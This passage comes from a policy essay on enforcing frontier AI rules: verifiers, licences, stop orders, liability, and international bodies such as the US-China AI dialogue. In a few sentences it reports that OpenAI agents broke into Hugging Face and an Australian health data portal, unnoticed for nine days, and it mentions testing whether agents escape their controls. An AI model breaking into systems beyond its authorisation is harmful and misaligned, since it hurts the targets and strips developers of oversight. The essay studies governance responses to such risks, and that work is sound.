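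Disclosure is inexpensive and helps later enforcement, since it is easier to prove that a company's report was false than that its engineers were careless. It works poorly when readers can't judge or act on what they are told. For biological dangers, a detailed public account of what a model can do may also help people who want to misuse it, which is a good reason to send the details to an official who can act on them.

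### Outside auditors

An auditor can look for what a company has left out of its reports. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have made audits voluntary and given developers certified by a state-approved private body some protection in lawsuits. Illinois has made audits compulsory from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would check only whether a large developer was following its own safety framework, so a company could pass by setting itself easy rules and obeying them. The very largest developers would therefore also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Schuett and colleagues give some support to this arrangement. In arguing for broad principles, they assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them, and the bill gives much of that assessment to private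 verifiers.

The bill's standard is lenient. A model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is ten deaths on average. American agencies often value a life at about $13 million when they assess regulations, so the risk comes to $130 million. A model that would bring $5 billion in benefits passes, even if a $10 million safeguard would remove most of the danger. The bill doesn't say that verifiers must calculate it this way, and they would mostly be guessing at the probabilities. But a requirement to adopt every safeguard worth its cost would be stricter and probably easier to apply.

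Each developer would choose its own verifier and presumably pay it. A strict verifier could lose the contract to a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling.

Some of the best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues described a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited cut pollution. The experiment changed several things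 at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved. Rechecking may also help less with catastrophic risk from AI, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but a second opinion about the risk may only add another guess.

Besides random assignment, Anthropic suggested a common industry fund to pay evaluators, and a waiting period before they could take jobs with developers. The FRONTIER Act lets the developer choose its verifier but makes leniency risky for the verifier. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. Officials could also order a second assessment to check the first. These rules should help, though they work best after someone has discovered the verifier's mistake.

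Verification might also start late. The official would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. Even if everybody met the deadlines, the largest companies could be without a verifier for 18 months after the bill became law.

Once the system was running, the verifier could see any record it reasonably needed, but only if it asked. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to volunteer the virus finding. Suppose the verifier hears about it anyway and decides its earlier approval no longer holds. It then has seven days to tell the developer and the government. The developer has seven days to describe what it plans to do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether the plan is adequate. The release is three weeks away, so the model could be on sale before they finish.

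The verifier might conclude that the plan was inadequate, but the bill sets no fine for that. It punishes developers for failing to hire a verifier, withholding records or misleading officials. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Representative Trahan's November revision would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This may be the most useful change in her revision for a case like the virus finding, because officials could demand a repair without proving an emergency.

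### Licences

Under the July bill, large developers would have to register by naming their owners and contacts and paying a fee. Officials couldn't refuse a registration on the grounds that the company's models were dangerous. A company that didn't register would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, a trivial sum for a large developer.

Requiring a licence to release a model is a much stronger power, because the developer has to wait for permission. The managers would have to submit their test results and show that the safeguards worked, so officials wouldn't need to discover the virus finding themselves and then persuade a court to act. A licensing agency can still make mistakes if the developer hides its results or never runs the right test, so it needs its own testers.

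The agency may also be too cautious. The public will blame officials for a disaster caused by a model they approved, but few people will notice a useful medical tool that arrived a year late. Officials might reasonably ask for one more test. A deadline for decisions would help if the agency had enough staff to meet it.

Representative Jayapal's proposed charters are close to licences for whole companies. The charters would need renewal every ten years, and Congress would have to approve companies worth at least $1 billion. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns. The testing requirement fits the virus case well. Congress's role is harder to defend, because its members are no better than agency officials at judging safeguards, and companies can contribute to their campaigns.

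In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues questioned whether licensing was feasible. They argued that advocates of licensing, disclosure, registration and audits tended to overlook technical and institutional obstacles, and that a rule serving one goal often conflicts with another goal. The main technical obstacle to licensing is the lack of a standard for judging applications. Aircraft inspectors can use a century of experience with crashes, but nobody has comparable evidence about which AI safeguards prevent catastrophes, so an agency might refuse safe models and license dangerous ones. This objection is strong against licensing hundreds of models, but weaker for a few specific dangers, such as help with making a virus, where testers can at least check whether the safeguards work.

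If a regulator can measure safety, it still has to decide who must meet the standard. The model by Laufer and colleagues, in which a specialist firm adapts a developer's product, helps here. The regulator moves first and can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or for both. If either firm drops out, both get nothing. Otherwise the developer brings safety to β₀, the specialist raises it to β₁, and in the simplest version their profits are:

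developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. In the earlier example, r was $4, the firms split the revenue equally, c₀ and c₁ were both 1, and each firm made $3 without a rule.

With these numbers, a minimum below 1.5 units for the specialist's finished product changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by investing. A minimum between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe, as the minimum of 1.8 did earlier. A minimum above 2 makes the product safer, but the developer invests only enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist makes no profit.

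Suppose the developer must supply at least 1.5 units of safety and the finished product must have 3. Each firm adds 1.5 units and makes $3.75, so the product is safer and both firms earn more than they did without a rule. Both gain because an extra unit of safety brings in $4 in total, but the firm that pays for it gets only $2 of that. Each firm therefore wants the other to add more, and the rule makes both add more.

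Laufer and colleagues found similar effects in a version where the firms also invest in performance. In one simulation with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields. Laufer and colleagues assume that everyone complies, so their theory is of little help in judging an enforcer that can only publish reports. They also assume that safer products earn more, which is plausible for a hiring program that might get its buyer sued but less so for the virus danger, because most of the victims would not be customers and few customers would pay extra to protect them. A rule may still be necessary for such dangers, but the companies probably won't profit from it.

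### Orders to stop

If an enforcer relies on emergency orders, a company can operate until officials find a reason to intervene. The July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if its developer hasn't released it. The order could be narrow. In response to the virus finding, for example, the secretary could let approved researchers use the model but forbid public release until the safeguards improved.

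The secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Normally the developer would first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order would need written findings. The table shows how long the process could take if both sides used nearly all the time allowed.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
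| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary gives a decision after the hearing |
| 44 | The secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one expires |
| 134 | The final order expires, unless the secretary renews it on the basis of new findings |

The schedule is tight for officials. If the secretary missed the 45-day limit, the order would expire and the secretary couldn't issue another on substantially the same facts. A department without enough technical staff might miss the deadline and lose its power over a dangerous model.

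The schedule is also hard on developers. No court could review the provisional order until the secretary made it final, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. A company that earned $40 billion a year from one model could lose about $5 billion in sales in 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

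It is also unclear how close an attack must be, though Congress could settle this with one sentence. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of great harm. Read literally, this means the chance has to exist now but the attack could be far off, which would cover the virus finding. Fathom evidently understood the power more narrowly, and a judge might agree, because the section is about emergencies.

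Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge before restricting a model. The July bill shares the draft's limit on other agencies. According to Representative Trahan's office, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the secretary's order. The bills differ mainly in what happens while the evidence is uncertain. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays in use until the government convinces a judge, while under the July bill it can be off the market while the government prepares its case.

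Anthropic's approach gives better protection against a president who wants to punish a company for political reasons, since the commerce secretary works for the president and a judge doesn't. It can also be fast, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day. But a judge may know little about virology and have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. If the evidence is mixed, a judge reluctant to intervene might leave the model on sale.

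In its June framework, Anthropic had also suggested a compromise in which the agency could act first in an emergency, but its order would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This seems better than either bill. Officials could stop the release in the virus case immediately, and a judge could review the order within, say, ten days instead of waiting until it was final. Anthropic also suggested that the agency should act only on specific violations, not on its own assessment of risk. That would reduce the danger of abuse, but it would also prevent officials from acting when they found a danger that the developer and its evaluator had missed.

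The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, since no stop order can work without it. Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it's unclear whether it would have covered that attack, or the virus finding before release.

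The July bill's orders would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its output. They would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but not someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded published weights.

### Liability after harm

If the managers released the model and someone used it to make the virus, victims could sue. In an American negligence case, they would usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure helped cause their injuries. The company would blame the attacker, but the testers' report would be strong evidence that the company had foreseen the crime. New EU rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. People injured by defective software won't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they will still have to prove the defect and that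 it caused their injuries.

The threat of a lawsuit can give a company's managers a reason to fix safeguards before any harm occurs, without regulators having to write a standard first. But it may also give managers a reason to discourage testers from looking for dangers or writing them down. A duty to test reduces that temptation, so liability works better when combined with such a duty.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a $1 billion safeguard that removes the danger is well worth buying for society. But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $200 million and it has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, because an insurer would want to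 inspect the company before covering it, but few insurers would accept a $500 billion risk.

Ball proposed letting developers volunteer for oversight by government-approved private bodies. As a reward, those certified as meeting a higher standard of care would be protected from injury and damage claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies would compete, so society could learn which methods worked. In the virus case, the victims probably couldn't sue a certified developer for the attacker's misuse. Ball included safeguards to stop the private bodies competing to be lenient, but the victims would still lose their claim if those safeguards failed. Anthropic, by contrast, argued that complying with a federal regime shouldn't by itself protect a developer from lawsuits.

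The July bill protects verifiers instead of developers. After a catastrophe, people could sue a licensed verifier only over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small non-profit might refuse to assess a company for fear that lawsuits over the company's failure could bankrupt it. But under the bill, even a grossly careless verifier would risk only its licence. A cap on damages would be a better compromise, since a verifier could insure against a known maximum and would still risk having to pay damages if it didn't do its job.

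## Can rules be enforced across borders?

Even the strongest national regulator can't send an inspector to a laboratory in another country. This worried governments in 2023 because people can easily use AI models across borders. A chatbot running in California can answer someone in Nairobi, and anyone with an internet connection can download an open-weight model. Many people also feared that a country with strict rules would lose AI development to a more lenient one and then be unable to supervise it.

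An AI system can also cause harm outside the country where it was developed. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said this year that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Australia can apply its own criminal law to the break-in, but it has no right to inspect how OpenAI, a Californian company, tests its agents.

A government can regulate what a company offers in its territory wherever the company trained the model, so the concern that development will move abroad is easy to overstate. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes. The authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. The Chinese company claimed it didn't operate in Italy and wasn't subject to European law. The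 authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the model's weights.

### A panel to assess the evidence

In October 2023 several technology executives proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They included Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google. They thought policymakers lacked an independent account of what AI could do and where it was heading.

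For the IPCC, scientists review published evidence rather than do new research. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for governments to dispute the findings later. The panel's first report, in 1990, helped lead to the climate treaty that governments signed two years later. But the panel doesn't tell governments what to do, and it has no power to make anyone cut emissions.

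The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports. On that schedule, a panel that started work on GPT-4 in 2023 might not publish its conclusions until 2029. Climate scientists can also measure the atmosphere themselves, but much of the evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that built it. A panel that can't demand this evidence has to rely on what companies choose to publish.

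Such a panel would cost AI companies almost nothing, which may be part of its appeal to executives. It could still be useful, since governments are unlikely to agree on what inspectors should look for until they agree on what is dangerous.

### An agency to inspect developers

In May 2023, six days after Sam Altman appeared at the Senate, he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had proposed something much stronger in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI far more capable than people. The body would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed them, and require audits.

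They proposed reaching this in stages, with companies first adopting some of the rules voluntarily and individual countries then making them law. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Less capable models would be exempt from licences and audits. The three also raised the possibility of a worldwide limit on the annual growth of frontier capabilities.

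António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the international agency of atomic energy is today". He pointed out that only member states could create one, according to Global News' *AI watchdog agency proposal gets backing from UN chief* (2023). Rishi Sunak also liked the idea, but in October he announced a national institute instead.

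OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use could make such an agency workable. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, and each of its chips does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The developer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A site like that is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so an agency could also compare their sales records with the chips its inspectors find in each building.

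A finished model is much easier to hide than the chips used to train it. At two bytes a parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector who counted every chip in the building after the training run could still miss a copy of the model on such a drive.

Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. The same data centre can forecast the weather, answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model. Inspectors would need to examine its records and test the models, and companies and governments would worry about inspectors leaking their secrets. A developer could also divide a training run among ten smaller sites, though this is technically harder.

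Nuclear inspectors have some advantages over an AI agency. A bomb needs a certain amount of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that amount doesn't fall much from year to year. The compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls quickly, so an AI agency would have to watch more and smaller sites over time. OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", partly because the cost of building it falls every year. The agency OpenAI proposed would gradually run into the same problem as that cost fell.

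An international AI agency would differ from the IAEA most in who has to accept inspection. The IAEA's compulsory inspections mainly cover countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, because most of the leading developers are there.

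The IAEA can't punish anyone either. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where each of those five states has a veto. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union helped create the IAEA in 1957, during the Cold War, so rivalry between two powers doesn't rule out an agency that both find useful.

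### What governments have built

Governments have set up several international scientific panels on AI but no international inspectorate. The first was the International AI Safety Report, which they commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts produce it roughly once a year, with shorter updates in between, a much faster pace than the IPCC's. It assesses evidence but does not recommend policies.

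A United Nations advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 considered an international AI agency but didn't recommend creating one yet. It preferred a scientific panel, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, publishes a report every year and can't examine military uses of AI. The General Assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

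The two panels overlap considerably. The UN panel has the better claim to speak for countries without large AI companies, because nearly every country has a vote in the General Assembly. Such broad participation could make the panel slower to agree on anything its members' governments dislike, although members are supposed to serve as individuals.

Nine countries and the EU, but not China, also formed a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The institutes have tested models together to see whether their methods give the same results. If they could agree on a test, a developer might need to pass it only once, and no member could attract companies by offering an easier one. But the network has no authority over its members or over developers. In December 2025 it replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

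The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote a treaty on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. It legally binds governments that ratify it, but it lets them decide how to apply it to private companies and sets no penalties.

### From Seoul to Delhi

The next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the strongest promises about extreme risks. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Each company chose its own thresholds. At Bletchley, no company had promised to hold back a model. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement.

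France called its summit in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave safety a smaller place on the agenda. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain, by contrast, thought the statement contained too little about national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

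India's AI Impact Summit followed in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration required little of them, because it mostly concerned access to AI, economic growth and voluntary cooperation. The American delegation endorsed it while rejecting global governance of AI.

The change of American president and the wider range of countries attending each explain part of this shift. A government with no frontier developer in its country can do little to stop OpenAI from losing control of a model, and has good reason to care more about whether its schools and hospitals can afford the technology. This makes a summit of 90 countries a poor place to negotiate limits on frontier models. The few governments that could impose such limits might make more progress by negotiating among themselves.

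### The United States and China

The two most important of those governments have started talking. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little followed until May 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to begin a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

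China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, confirmed both in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) but used the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence". In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

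The policy consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that an obvious trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their large developers report such incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. In the United States, only states require such reports so far.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and for nine days afterwards the company didn't know they were responsible, so the American government could not have learned it from OpenAI. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent those nine days suspecting American spies. A hotline could help to calm such a crisis, but only after the developer had noticed what its agents were doing, and only if the other side believed that the attack was an accident.

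Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could be valuable even between rivals, because a better test for whether an agent will escape its controls makes both countries safer. A test for hacking ability is riskier to share, since it may reveal how to build a better hacking model.

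Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but his words allow two readings. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then saying that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that picks a single target on its own might break the first rule but not the second.

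The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. Checking compliance would be extremely difficult, because an army could remove the human from a decision with a software update. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that even with a human involved, commanders under pressure may accept whatever the machine recommends, so the human decides very little.

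Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced results by the start of December. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. The United States is ahead, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reasons to avoid limits on its own developers.

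China and the United States also disagree about where global rules should come from. A Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) wanted the United Nations to be the main channel. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships in July with 28 countries, most of them developing countries. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

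### Who can compel a foreign developer?

None of the international bodies or summit agreements can compel a developer to do anything. A government can enforce its rules on a foreign company only when it controls something the company wants.

| Body, agreement or law | What it does | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Assesses evidence | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel | Assesses evidence, except on military AI | Nobody |
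| Network of institutes | Compares and develops tests | Nobody |
| Summit declarations and company commitments | Record promises | Nobody |
| Council of Europe treaty | Sets duties for governments | Governments that ratify it, though without penalties |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Exchanges views and, eventually, warnings | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Regulates AI offered in the EU | Companies that offer it there, wherever they are based |
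| US export controls | Restrict sales of advanced chips | Chip sellers, and indirectly their foreign customers |

The EU's power over foreign developers depends on its market, so a developer can escape the AI Act by giving up European customers. The Act also does little about a model that the developer uses only in its own laboratory.

American export controls can affect a model before anyone trains it. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. The controls are meant to keep America's lead, and they do not require Chinese developers to test their models for danger.

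The United States could use the same power for safety, by selling chips only to buyers who agreed to report large training runs or admit inspectors. This would come closest to the agency OpenAI described in 2023, though other countries would reasonably ask who was inspecting the Americans. The arrangement would work only while buyers had no good alternative. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s as it tried to develop its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. If China succeeds, its developers will be able to train large models on chips the United States doesn't control.
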